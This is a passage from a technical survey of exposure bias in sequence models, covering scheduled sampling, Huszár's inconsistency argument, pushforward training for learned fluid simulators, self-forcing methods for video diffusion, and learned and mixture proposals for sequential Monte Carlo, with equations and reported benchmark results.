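On names in tweets, the tagging score was 47.5 with teacher forcing, 48.9 with scheduled sampling and 49.4 with DAgger and the dynamic oracle. Most of the gain came from training on the model's own tags, and better targets added a little more. The oracle did not help in translation, where Yang and colleagues started from a trained model with a BLEU score of 11.67 and got 11.44 at best from five more rounds with the oracle. The oracle added little by that stage because, after 21 rounds of ordinary training, its completions beat a plain copy of the reference by only 0.1 BLEU points with a narrow search, compared with 3 points after two rounds.

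### A language with two sentences

A better program can fix misaligned words. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) found a deeper flaw that remains even when every word is in the right place and the model has made no mistake.

If a language has only two sentences, AA and BB, which occur equally often, a model trained with teacher forcing learns it perfectly. The model picks A or B with equal probability as the first word, then repeats that word.

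A model trained only on its own first words ($\epsilon=0$) correctly picks A as the first word half the time. But the program drew the training sentence before the model picked anything, so the target for the second word is equally likely to be A or B, whichever word the model picked. The first word contains no information about the target, so the model learns to ignore it and to give A and B equal probability every time. Half of the strings it writes are AB or BA, which do not exist in the language.

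With half of the first words correct ($\epsilon=0.5$), the second word matches the first in all of those cases and in half of the others, which makes 75%. In general, let $q$ be the probability that the model repeats the first word. Leaving out constants, its average loss on the second word is

$$-\Big(\epsilon+\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\Big)\log q\;-\;\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\,\log(1-q),$$

and this is smallest at

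$$q=\frac{1+\epsilon}{2}.$$

So the model generates an impossible string with probability $(1-\epsilon)/2$. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the wrong distribution minimizes the loss.

Huszár's general result covers any distribution $P$ over two-word sequences. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the frequencies of the first and second words, and $Q$ for the model. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

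$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\epsilon\,\mathbb E_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_2|z)\,\|\,Q(x_2|z)\big)+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_2\,\|\,Q(x_2|z)\big).$$

The middle term is ordinary teacher forcing. The last term pulls the model towards the overall frequencies of second words, regardless of the first word. As $\epsilon$ goes to 0, the best model treats the two words as independent, and for values between 0 and 1 it falls between that model and the true distribution. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent, because it can miss the true distribution even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it. Huszár suggests that on long sequences a network could reach this solution by counting positions and ignoring the words. If the two-sentence language had sentences of ten letters, all A or all B, such a network would write a valid sentence 0.2% of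 the time.

A dynamic oracle like the one Yang and colleagues built does not fix this. If the reference is BB and the model has written A, the continuation that best matches the reference is B, which gives AB. One reference sentence is not enough to determine the right continuation, A, which has to come from an expert who knows the language.

### Why it can help anyway

An inconsistent method won a captioning competition. Huszár guessed that its training had stopped before it converged, and that it beat teacher forcing partly by luck.

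The severity of the flaw depends on how many good answers there are. In the two-sentence language, the targets become wrong when the model chooses a different valid sentence from the one in the data. When the input nearly determines the output, the model's own word is usually the reference word, so the targets stay correct. In free writing, many different words can be valid, so the targets are wrong more often. Bengio and colleagues tested scheduled sampling on parsing, where most sentences have a single correct grammatical structure, and it raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1.

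The flaw also matters less when the user wants one good answer rather than a fair sample of all answers. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the model for the two-sentence language repeats the first word with probability 0.75, so a decoder that always takes the most probable word makes no mistakes. Consistency is also a guarantee only about models that can represent the true distribution, and few real models can. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts Huszár's objection but notes that scheduled sampling has the advantage of being simpler than its own method, which needs a second network.

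Professor forcing and MIXER avoid word-by-word targets by judging whole sequences. In professor forcing, a second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell whether the model is running on reference words or its own, and the model learns to make the two cases indistinguishable. MIXER, which Ranzato and colleagues proposed when they named exposure bias, starts with teacher forcing and gradually has the model generate more of the sentence. It then scores the finished sentence with a metric such as BLEU and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring sentences more likely. In the translation test by Yang and colleagues, MIXER reached 12.04, a small gain over the starting model's 11.67. Scoring the whole sequence avoids targets that are misaligned with the prefix, but a single score for 20 words gives the model little information about which word was wrong.

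### Targets that are physical states

A simulated fluid with a known starting point has one correct future, so the problem of several valid continuations largely disappears. Training a learned simulator to return to the true path after it strays a little is therefore reasonable.

Data as Demonstrator, introduced by Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell in 2015, adapts DAgger to time series by using the recording in place of the expert. After ordinary one-step training, it runs the model on its own outputs alongside each recording and pairs every state the model reaches, $\hat x_t$, with the recorded next state, $x_{t+1}$.

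These labels differ slightly from those an expert would give. Suppose an object's excess temperature falls by 10% at each step. The true value is 10 degrees, so the next recorded value is 9, but the model has drifted to 10.5. The correct next value from 10.5 is 9.45, but the training target is 9. If 10.5 also occurs as a true state in other recordings, the model receives two different targets for the same input, and a model trained on squared error will predict a value between them. This is a mild form of the two-sentence problem. The conflict does little harm if the drift is small, or if the model's errors look unlike any real state, as when it predicts jagged ripples in a smooth fluid. The model can then learn to remove the ripples without changing how it treats real states.

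A cheaper approach is to add random noise to the recorded inputs and leave the targets alone. This needs no rollouts, but real errors have structure that random noise lacks. The pushforward trick of Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, uses the simulator's own errors as the noise. Let $u^k$ be the true state at step $k$ and $f$ the learned simulator. The loss is

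$$\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(u^k),\,u^{k+1}\big)+\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(\hat u^k),\,u^{k+1}\big),\qquad \hat u^k=f(u^{k-1}).$$

The first term is the ordinary one-step training loss. For the second, the program runs the simulator for one step from a true state and trains it to produce the correct state on the next step. It computes gradients only through the last step and treats $\hat u^k$ as a fixed input. Brandstetter and colleagues found this more stable than training through both steps. They were not sure why, but guessed that training through both steps teaches the simulator to make the perturbations too small to be useful for training.

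They tested it on Burgers' equation, a simple model of how shock waves form, and measured how many steps a simulator ran before its error passed 10%. Simulators trained with the pushforward trick lasted far longer than those trained without it. Gaussian noise made the simulator more stable but less accurate, so it did worse than no noise. When they applied their methods to another well-known network, the Fourier neural operator, its accumulated error fell from 11.93 to 0.54 on the finest grid. Part of that gain came from predicting many time steps per call, which left fewer chances to feed an error back in. On a harder family of equations and the coarsest grid, the error fell only from 3.26 to 2.38.

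As with text, it matters when in training the model is fed its own outputs. *BubbleML* (2023), a set of benchmarks on boiling liquids, raises the probability of a pushforward step in proportion to training progress, so it is 50% at the halfway point. Using pushforward on every batch from the start failed.

*Solver-in-the-Loop* (2020) goes further for networks that correct the output of a conventional physics solver. It runs the solver and network together for many steps and sends the training signal back through every step, so the network can learn how a correction now affects errors later. This requires a differentiable solver, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in the solver's input changes its output.

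### Video models

A video model can be compared against a true next frame, as a simulator can, but many other continuations would also be valid, as with a language model. Most current systems use diffusion, which produces a frame or a short chunk of frames by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, using the earlier frames as input. If the model generated those earlier frames itself, small errors in colour and texture can grow until the picture is badly degraded.

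*Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains why it is hard to train a video model on its own outputs. The usual training loss requires the correct continuation of the frames the model has just generated, and no such footage exists. Three methods from 2025 avoid this problem in different ways.

*End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Resampling Forcing, the method closest to scheduled sampling. It adds noise to each frame of a real video, then has the model denoise the frames in order, using the frames it has already denoised as context. The result resembles the original but contains the model's own errors. The model is then trained with this degraded video as history and the real frames as targets.

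The amount of noise determines how far the history can stray. Without noise, the method is teacher forcing and errors accumulate. With a lot of noise, the model can turn a frame into something so different that the real next frame is no longer a sensible continuation. Guo and colleagues found that models trained with this much noise drift in content because they learn to disregard earlier frames, as Huszár's argument would predict. Moderate noise worked best. In a comparison of ways to damage the history, visual quality was 61.9 with plain Gaussian noise, 62.5 when the model denoised each frame separately, and 64.3 when it denoised them in sequence.

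*BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gets its targets by playing the model's videos backwards. A rollout that starts from a real frame and slowly degrades becomes, in reverse, a video that starts degraded and recovers. The method labels it as a reversed video, adds it to the data and retrains the model, as in DAgger. On 50-second videos, the loss of image quality over time grew from 7.3 to 11.8 points after the first round, because the model overcorrected from too much colour to too little. It fell to 5.9 after the second round and 3.6 after the third. The method assumes that a reversed video is still plausible, which is more reasonable for a person walking than for a glass breaking.

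Self Forcing, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, gives up on target frames. The model generates a whole video from its own frames during training, and the loss compares the distribution of such videos with that of real ones. In the main version, the training signal is

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(s_{\text{real}}(\hat x_\sigma)-s_{\text{fake}}(\hat x_\sigma)\big)\,\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial\theta}\Big],$$

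where $\hat x$ is the generated video and $\hat x_\sigma$ is the same video with noise added. Each $s$ is a direction in which to change the noisy video to make it more probable. A large pretrained model supplies the direction for real videos, and a second network, trained on the learner's current output, supplies the one for generated videos. The learner moves along the difference. No particular next frame is right or wrong, so a different but valid future costs nothing, and the two-sentence problem does not arise.

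To save memory, each generated frame receives a training signal through only one of its noise-removal steps, and none through the frames before it. Training took about an hour and a half on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Huang and colleagues also trained models with the same loss but different earlier frames. These are overall scores out of 100 on VBench, a standard test of video quality:

| Earlier frames in training | Video made in 3-frame chunks | Video made frame by frame |
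|---|---|---|
| Real (teacher forcing) | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| Real, with added noise | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| The model's own (Self Forcing) | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Generating one frame at a time triples the number of steps at which the model takes its own output as input. The teacher-forced model's score dropped by about 4 points, while Self Forcing's barely changed. This is good evidence that Self Forcing's gain comes from handling drift and not just from a better loss.

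However, the loss is a form of reverse KL divergence, so the model can end up producing only a few safe kinds of video. Po and colleagues found that Self Forcing produced sharper frames than their own method (64.8 against 59.4) but much less convincing motion (73.9 against 87.6), with little movement in later frames.

### Videos longer than the training rollouts

Self Forcing trains on five-second rollouts, which delays the mismatch between training and inference until a video runs past five seconds. Huang and colleagues report that quality drops in much longer videos, and *Recency Forcing* (2026) shows colour, texture and sharpness drifting steadily over 60 seconds.

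Much of the work in 2026 tries to push it further out. *Vorch-Streamer* (2026), which generates video with speech, first trains on damaged history and then adds long rollouts of the model's own, because artificial damage does not reproduce the errors that build up over time. Rolling Forcing and a similar system, LongLive, also train on long videos. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Forcing*, keep short rollouts but change what the model sees. While a new chunk is still mostly noise, the model consults rough, half-finished versions of the earlier chunks, and it moves to cleaner versions as the new chunk takes shape. They compared the methods on 30-second videos, with drift measured as the change in image quality between the first and last five seconds:

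| Method | Trained on long videos | Overall score | Motion and consistency | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | No | 71.1 | 85.4 | 2.21 |
| Trajectory Forcing | No | 74.0 | 90.4 | 1.38 |
| Rolling Forcing | Yes | 71.4 | 82.0 | 0.56 |
| LongLive | Yes | 71.5 | 81.3 | 0.60 |

Long training rollouts gave the least drift, as the theory of exposure bias suggests. But the two systems that used them also scored lowest on motion and consistency, and a video with little motion has less opportunity to drift. Wang and colleagues also note that colours shift and frames blur even when training conditions match those in use, so exposure bias cannot be the only cause of drift.

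How a model is trained before it uses its own rollouts also matters. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) starts with teacher forcing and uses self-generated rollouts only in the last stage. It criticizes Self Forcing's initial training, in which the model learns to copy a teacher that has access to future frames. The teacher can produce different outputs for the same past frames, so a student given only the past frames learns the average of those outputs.

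Recent papers have also revisited whether to train through the history. According to *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), Self Forcing treats the stored record of earlier frames as a fixed input, so the model never learns to write a record that is useful for later frames. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) raises the same objection and reports better long videos after changing how the model writes this record. *Solaris* (2026), a model that simulates multiplayer Minecraft, gets better pictures by sending the training signal back through the stored frames, with a memory-saving method that makes this practical. For fluids, however, Brandstetter and colleagues found that cutting the signal worked better. The difference may come from the losses. A simulator trained through two steps can reduce its loss by making the first step's errors easy to correct, while a loss on the whole video penalises faults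 in the early frames directly.

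## Two sources of training states in learned inference

A learned proposal for a hidden path can drift like a learned simulator or a video model, because it continues from its own earlier samples. But in inference, the probabilistic model can generate as many examples with known hidden paths as an engineer wants, and importance weights can correct some of the proposal's mistakes while it runs.

### Propose, weight, resample

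Learned proposals often run inside sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), the general form of the particle filter. An SMC program builds $N$ hidden paths in parallel, and each path is a particle. In the version that Naesseth and colleagues describe, the program repeats three steps for every new reading $y_t$:

1. Propose: extend each particle with a position $x_t$ sampled from $q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y_{1:t})$.
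2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by the factor below, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

$$\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,p(y_t\mid x_{1:t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y_{1:t})}$$

3. Resample: draw $N$ particles with replacement, using the weights as probabilities, and give all the copies equal weight.

Suppose the new reading is 3, with noise of variance 1, and the proposal is the prior. The prior then cancels from the weight factor, leaving the likelihood. Four equally weighted particles that land on 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5 get new weights of 3%, 23%, 64% and 10%, for an effective sample size of 2.1. After resampling, the particle at 2.5 has about 2.5 copies on average, and the one at 0.5 has usually disappeared.

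Resampling interrupts drift because a path that strays from the readings gets a low weight and soon drops out. Naesseth and colleagues compared SMC with and without resampling, using 10 particles and the prior as the proposal. Without resampling, the average log probability per step fell from −2.76 on 10-step paths to −9.86 on 40-step paths. With resampling, it fell only from −2.47 to −2.77. But resampling also makes the paths less varied, and after many rounds of copying, all the surviving paths may share the same early positions. Many programs therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below $N/2$.

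### Why engineers want a learned proposal

Resampling can only choose among positions the proposal has produced. The simplest particle filter, the bootstrap filter, proposes from the prior, which does not depend on the new reading. If the reading is precise, most particles land in the wrong place and the program copies the few that happened to land well.

*Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models* (Paige and Wood, 2016) gives an example with 20 household devices, each on or off, which makes about a million combinations. The only reading is a noisy total of the energy they use. With 100 particles and the prior as the proposal, all the particles descended from a single ancestor almost immediately. A learned proposal preserved more separate ancestral lines over the 30 steps.

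The best proposal that uses only the current reading is $p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y_t)$. With this proposal, the weighting factor doesn't depend on the position drawn, so the draw adds nothing to the spread of the weights. Few models have a formula for this proposal, and the classical approximations are slow. *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (Gu, Ghahramani and Turner, 2015) timed several filters on a sequence of 1,000 readings. The bootstrap filter took 0.8 seconds, filters with a trained network took 1.7 to 2.7 seconds, and the unscented particle filter, which fits a bell curve for every particle, took 41 seconds. The programs were not equally optimised, so these times are only a rough guide.

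### Rollouts from the prior

A proposal should match the posterior, but nobody can sample from the posterior to make training examples. Averaging over data sets removes this obstacle. If the readings come from the model itself, then

$$\mathbb E_{p(y)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid y)\,\|\,q(x\mid y)\big)=-\,\mathbb E_{p(x,y)}\big[\log q(x\mid y)\big]+\text{const}.$$

The left-hand side is the forward KL divergence that the engineer wants to reduce. The right-hand side requires only pairs of a hidden path and its readings, which a simulator produces by sampling a path from the prior and then sampling readings for it. For any set of simulated readings, the path that produced them is an exact sample from the posterior, so the labels are correct and take only computing time to produce.

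*Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) applies this to almost any program that makes random choices. Such a program normally compares its output with observed data. For training, the system replaces each comparison with a random draw of simulated data, so every run produces choices and matching data. A recurrent network learns to predict each choice from the data and the earlier choices. The system uses each batch only once, so the network cannot overfit to a fixed training set.

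By the chain rule, the loss is the sum of $-\log q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y)$ over the steps, where the earlier values $x_{1:t-1}$ always come from the simulator. Inference compilation is therefore teacher forcing with the simulator as the expert. The log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues is encouraging because the simulator can supply unlimited demonstrations. If the network can represent the posterior, enough simulation makes it accurate at any horizon. A less accurate network can drift into combinations of earlier values and data that the simulator rarely produces.

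How rare these states are in simulation depends on the size of the problem. In the one-dimensional tracking example, about 0.4% of simulated positions are above 6, so a million simulated steps include thousands of them. A network that needs only the last position and the next reading could learn from these what to do above 6. Simulation cannot cover a million combinations of devices nearly as well, and coverage is even worse if the network uses the whole path.

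The readings can be unfamiliar too. Le, Baydin and Wood tested their method on Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. They wrote a program that draws Captchas in several styles and trained networks on about 16 million simulated examples. The networks read between 91% and 99.9% of new images from the same program correctly, depending on the style. At first, they correctly read fewer than 10% of the real images, which comprised 500 each from Wikipedia and Facebook. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's font sizes and image noise several times, accuracy rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook.

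Drift alone cannot explain this drop, because the networks also ran on their own earlier choices when reading simulated images, and they still read more than nine in ten correctly. The real images differed from the simulated ones, and training on samples from the prior does not protect against that difference. Paige and Wood note that their method needs a model that could plausibly have produced the real data. Le, Baydin and Wood recommend a simulator with too much variety over one with too little.

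### The proposal's own rollouts

Another way to train the proposal is to run it on the readings of interest and learn from the particles that turn out well. Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo (NASMC), the method of Gu and colleagues, runs SMC with the current proposal and then changes the network's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_t^{n}\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi\big(x_t^{n}\mid x_{1:t-1}^{n},\,y_{1:t}\big),$$

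where $w_t^n$ is the rescaled weight of particle $n$ at step $t$. This makes each sampled position more probable in proportion to its weight. The aim is again to reduce the forward KL divergence, but now for the readings that the program is working on.

As in DAgger, the training states come from the learner's own rollouts, including paths that stray, at least until resampling removes them. But there is no expert to label those states. The weights only show which of the sampled positions fit best, so the labels are estimates.

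The earlier example of outcomes A and B shows how inaccurate these estimates can be. The target gives each outcome 50%, but the proposal returns A 80% of the time. With a single particle, the rescaled weight is always 1, so the training labels average 80% A, the same as the proposal. A's average share falls to 70% with two particles and 55% with ten, and it approaches 50% as the number of particles grows. If the proposal never returns B, every label is A regardless of the number of particles, and training cannot correct the omission.

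NASMC's labels also leave out later readings, because the weight at step $t$ depends only on readings up to that step. Gu and colleagues accepted some bias from this because using the weights from the end of the sequence would have made the labels very noisy. By then, most particles share the same early positions.

They tested NASMC on a standard problem in which the reading is the square of the hidden value, divided by 20, plus noise. The reading contains no information about the sign, so the posterior often has two separate peaks. The error is the root mean squared distance between the filter's average estimate and the true value, over 100 new sequences:

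| Proposal | Effective sample size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (bootstrap filter) | 36.7 | 3.27 |
| Extended Kalman particle filter | 60.2 | 3.58 |
| Unscented particle filter | 50.6 | 2.96 |
| Recurrent network, one bell curve | 69.6 | 3.51 |
| Recurrent network, three bell curves | 69.3 | 2.61 |
| Recurrent network, three bell curves, given the model's dynamics | 76.7 | 2.51 |

The best network doubled the bootstrap filter's effective sample size and cut its error by almost a quarter. The network with one bell curve had nearly twice the bootstrap filter's effective sample size but a larger error. It may have covered only one of the two signs, which would not show up in the effective sample size. That probably doesn't fully explain the larger error, because another network with one bell curve and access to the model's dynamics had an error of only 2.57.

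Gu and colleagues used simulated readings in this test, so it shows the value of training on the proposal's own states but not of training on real data. They used real data to train a model of polyphonic music, with 10 particles. NASMC fit held-out music better than the bootstrap filter on three of four collections and slightly worse on the fourth, of piano music (7.61 against 7.50, where lower is better). In another experiment, where SMC ran inside a larger method for estimating the model's noise levels, the learned proposal helped a lot with 10 particles but hardly at all with 100.

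A compromise is to take the labels from a much larger run. Perov, Le and Wood (2015), in *Data-driven Sequential Monte Carlo in Probabilistic Programming*, ran SMC with 5,000 particles on real football video and trained a small network on the results to assign each coloured pixel to a moving object. With 10 particles, the network reached log weights that the prior needed thousands of particles to match. But with many particles the prior scored better on detecting and tracking the players, which suggests that the model's most probable explanations were not always the most accurate. Fixed probabilities chosen by hand worked about as well as the network, so little of the gain came from learning.

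### Wake and sleep updates compared

Both kinds of training appear in versions of wake-sleep, an algorithm that Hinton, Dayan and colleagues published in 1995. It learns a probabilistic model and an inference network (the proposal) together. The model always learns from real data, with hidden values that the network proposes. In the sleep update, the network learns from pairs of hidden values and data that the current model simulates, as in inference compilation. In the reweighted version that Bornschein and Bengio introduced in 2015, the wake update trains the network on its own weighted proposals for real data, much as NASMC does for sequences.

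Both updates are biased. The sleep update trains on the wrong data while the model is wrong. The wake update uses the right data but estimates the labels from a limited number of particles. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) compared the two with equal amounts of sampling and found that either could perform better.

The sleep update did better on a small grammar that produces sentences such as "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". The hidden sequence is the series of grammatical rules that builds the sentence. The wake update works only if the network proposes rules that produce the given sentence, which it rarely did. The researchers relaxed this requirement by giving each proposal a likelihood of $\exp(-L^2)$, where $L$ is the number of single-character or similar edits between its sentence and the real one.

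A sentence 3 edits away then has about 1,100 times the likelihood of one 4 edits away. Nearly all the weight can therefore go to a proposal that is still wrong, and the network learns to imitate it. The sleep update avoids this because every simulated sentence comes with the rules that produced it. The sleep update kept improving as sampling increased, while the wake update improved only slightly. Le, Kosiorek and colleagues stopped slow runs after 100 hours and kept an average of only six of every ten runs for each method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

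The wake update did better than the sleep update on a mixture of 20 overlapping clusters, where the hidden value is the cluster that a data point came from. The researchers started the model far from the truth, with most of the probability on the early clusters, although the later ones were more common in the data. The sleep update therefore trained the network mostly on the wrong clusters. With 20 particles, the wake update learned the best model and learned it fastest. When the model started with equal probabilities for all clusters, which is closer to the truth, the sleep update did better.

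With only two particles and the bad start, both updates permanently lost clusters. The sleep update kept the first 10 clusters and gave the rest no probability, although they produced about two thirds of the data. The model learned only from clusters that the network proposed, and the network learned only from clusters that the model simulated, so the missing clusters could not return. The wake update kept the first 15 clusters. Drawing a fifth of its samples from a uniform distribution prevented it from losing clusters.

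These experiments provide more evidence about data and labels than about drift. Choosing a cluster is a single step, so no earlier mistake can affect it. The grammar involves a sequence of choices, but the inference network was scored with all earlier choices correct, as in perplexity. The accuracy of the learned grammar is better evidence about drift, because the model had to learn the grammar from the network's own proposals. The sleep update also produced the most accurate grammar, so a network trained only on correct prefixes was good enough to use on its own, at least for short sentences.

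The sleep update's disadvantage on the clusters also arose because the model was still learning. A fixed, accurate simulator produces data with the right distribution from the start. Le, Kosiorek and colleagues report that using both updates doubled the sampling and brought only minor improvements on their models.

### Exact targets without simulated labels

Srivastava and Darve (2026), in *Learning to Bias*, take their training states from a simulator but do not use its labels. Their Neural Optimal Particle Filter is for problems in which the engineer knows the formulas for the prior and the likelihood. The simulator supplies pairs of a previous position $x_{t-1}$ and a new reading $y_t$. For each pair, training minimises

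$$\mathbb E_{x_t\sim q}\big[\log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1},y_t)-\log p(x_t\mid x_{t-1})-\log p(y_t\mid x_t)\big].$$

Up to a constant, this is the reverse KL divergence from the proposal to the best one-step proposal. The network outputs a Gaussian and sets its mean by correcting the position that the model's dynamics predict without noise. At run time, the filter uses ordinary importance weights and resampling.

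Srivastava and Darve tested the filter on four tasks of locating a moving robot. They compared it with the bootstrap filter and with an expensive method that tries 200 next positions for every particle and picks one according to how well it fits the reading. These are the effective sample sizes:

| Task | Particles | Prior | Learned proposal | 200 trials per particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, biased sensor | 2,000 | 599 | 1,383 | 1,345 |
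| Flat ground, distances and directions to landmarks | 10,000 | 8 | 2,290 | 574 |
| Flat ground, one distance | 10,000 | 1,526 | 4,140 | 5,400 |
| Three dimensions, four unlabelled distances | 50,000 | 1,118 | 6,584 | 15,051 |

On the first task, where the best one-step proposal has an exact formula, the learned proposal matched that proposal's effective sample size of 1,386. On the last task, the slower method had the larger effective sample size but took 1,476 seconds per run, compared with 138 for the learned proposal and 72 for the prior.

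On the last task, the learned filter had a large effective sample size, but its 90% region contained the true state at only 18% of the steps. The figure was 27% for the computationally demanding method and 0% for the bootstrap filter. The calculation assumes that the particles form a single bell-shaped cloud, which is doubtful for this task, so it may make the coverage look worse than it is.

None of the four tasks tests the proposal on particles outside its training states. The test paths come from the same simulators as the training paths, and no experiment displaces the particles or changes the simulator. Srivastava and Darve list this mismatch between particles and training states as their method's first limitation. They argue that the weights still lead to the right answer as long as the proposal gives some probability to every position the target allows, so a poor proposal only makes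 the weights more uneven. But that guarantee assumes unlimited particles, and with a few thousand, a proposal concentrated in the wrong place may put none of them near the true position.

The training loss gives the right target for any previous position and reading, including pairs that no simulation has produced. A direct remedy would therefore be to run the filter, collect the positions its particles reach, and train on those as well, as DAgger does, but without needing an expert to supply the targets. The target would still cover only one step and leave out later readings. The method also needs densities that a program can calculate and differentiate, and many simulators produce only samples.

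## Mixing prior and proposal rollouts with importance weights

The prior can produce every path the model allows, but few of its rollouts fit a given set of readings. A learned proposal usually produces rollouts that fit better, but it may rarely produce some paths with high posterior probability. A program can draw some rollouts from each source and correct for the mixture with importance weights. Mixing limits how large any weight can become and brings back paths the proposal has stopped producing. But it does not automatically train the proposal on drifted states, because weights that cover whole rollouts remove most of the emphasis on those states.

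In this method the readings stay fixed while the paths vary. Inference compilation is different, since it simulates new readings for every path.

### A limit on the weights

Let $a$ be the share of rollouts that come from the prior. For each rollout, the program picks the prior with probability $a$ and the proposal otherwise, then runs that source for all $T$ steps. With $x$ for the whole path and $y$ for all the readings, the density of the resulting rollouts is

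$$m(x)=a\,p(x)+(1-a)\,q(x\mid y).$$

The posterior is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, so the importance weight before rescaling is

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{a\,p(x)+(1-a)\,q(x\mid y)}.$$

The denominator is at least $a\,p(x)$. Putting $a\,p(x)$ in its place can only make the fraction larger, so

$$w(x)\;\le\;\frac{p(y\mid x)}{a}\;\le\;\frac{L_{\max}}{a},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest likelihood that any path gives the readings. This limit holds however small $q$ is. With the proposal alone there is no limit, because a path that $q$ almost never produces can have an enormous weight when it does occur.

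The denominator is also at least $(1-a)\,q(x\mid y)$, so no path weighs more than $1/(1-a)$ times what it would weigh under the proposal alone. Together, the two limits give a guarantee about the effective sample size. Write $E_m$, $E_q$ and $E_p$ for the effective sample size per draw, with many draws, from the mixture, the proposal and the prior. Then

$$E_m\;\ge\;\max\big((1-a)\,E_q,\;a\,E_p\big).$$

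With $a=0.2$, the mixture's effective sample size is at least 80% of the proposal's, and at least 20% of the prior's even if the proposal is very poor.

Hesterberg (1995) proposed and named this kind of mixture in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. In his version, the safe part is the target distribution, so no weight exceeds $1/a$. An inference program can't do that because it can't sample from its target, the posterior. With the prior as the safe part, the largest weight can be up to $L_{\max}/(a\,p(y))$ times the average weight, and this bound grows as the readings get more precise.

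In the earlier tracking example, the last position was 2 and the new reading was 3, with noise of variance 1. $L_{\max}$ is then about twice $p(y)$, so with $a=0.2$ no weight exceeds ten times the average. With a sensor noise variance of 0.01, the limit would be about 100 times the average. A long series of precise readings can make the limit too loose to be useful.

### An outcome the proposal almost never returns

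Suppose there are two outcomes, A and B. The prior gives B a probability of 0.1, and the likelihoods of A and B are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.09 for both, so the posterior is 50/50. The proposal, however, returns B only 1% of the time. With 20 draws:

| Source of the draws | Chance of B per draw | Chance that all 20 miss B | Weight of a B draw | Effective sample size per draw | Average share of the training weight on B |
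|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 1% | 82% | 9.0 | 0.04 | 15% |
| Mixture, $a=0.2$ | 2.8% | 57% | 3.2 | 0.11 | 30% |
| Mixture, $a=0.5$ | 5.5% | 32% | 1.6 | 0.21 | 39% |
| Prior only | 10% | 12% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 44% |

The effective sample sizes in the table are long-run values, but a single set of 20 draws that misses B would still give an effective sample size of 20, the maximum.

The last column matters for training, and its correct value is 50%. A network trained on many such sets of 20 draws learns to return B about 15% of the time when the draws come from the proposal alone, and about 30% with $a=0.2$. In the next round, the improved proposal finds B much more often.

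The prior alone would do best in this example, because there are only two outcomes. With 20 household devices or a long path, almost all of its draws would be wasted. Once the proposal has improved, keeping a share of prior draws reduces the effective sample size only slightly. If the proposal returned B half the time, as it should, the mixture with $a=0.2$ would still have an effective sample size of 0.97 per draw.

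Even a 20% share of prior draws leaves a large chance of missing B. To bring that chance below 5%, the program needs 106 draws from the mixture with $a=0.2$, compared with 299 from the proposal and 29 from the prior. The mixture limits the damage from a missed outcome, but the program still needs enough draws to find it.

### How much of the safe distribution to use

Hesterberg tested several shares on a small problem. The target was a standard normal distribution, and the task was to estimate both its mean and the 1% probability that a value exceeds 2.326. The specialised sampler was a normal distribution centred on 2.326. Each estimate used 40 draws and rescaled weights, and these are the root mean squared errors:

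| Share of draws from the target | Error in the 1% probability | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.6 points | 0.16 |

Without any draws from the target, the specialised sampler did worse than plain sampling even on the probability it was designed to estimate. Taking 10% of the draws from the target cut the error on that probability by three quarters. Weights that are not rescaled would have worked well for the 1% probability without any mixture, but they cannot be used when the posterior's denominator is unknown.

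In a larger test, Hesterberg simulated the oil stocks of an electric utility, which had about a 0.3% chance of running out in a given winter. Half of the 500 simulated winters were ordinary. In the other half, the simulation raised demand and cut supply in some months. With rescaled weights, this mixture was 175 times as efficient as plain simulation for estimating the expected cost of a shortage, and about as efficient or somewhat more so for most other quantities, such as the average stock. Without the ordinary winters, those other estimates would have been 20 or 3,000 times less efficient than plain simulation, depending on how the weights were calculated.

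Hesterberg generally used shares between 0.1 and 0.5. He advised a larger share when the specialised sampler is poor, when the user wants many different quantities, or when the weights are rescaled. All of these can apply to an untrained proposal, which suggests starting near 0.5 and reducing the share as the proposal improves. In *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals*, Li, Tan and Chen (2013) instead use a small pilot sample to choose the shares.

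Fixing the number of rollouts from each source also helps, compared with choosing the source at random for each rollout. With $a=0.2$ and 20 draws, exactly 4 come from the prior and 16 from the proposal. In the A/B example, this only lowers the chance of missing B from 57% to 56%, but in the oil simulation it made the shortage-cost estimate with rescaled weights 1.9 times as efficient.

### One density for both sources

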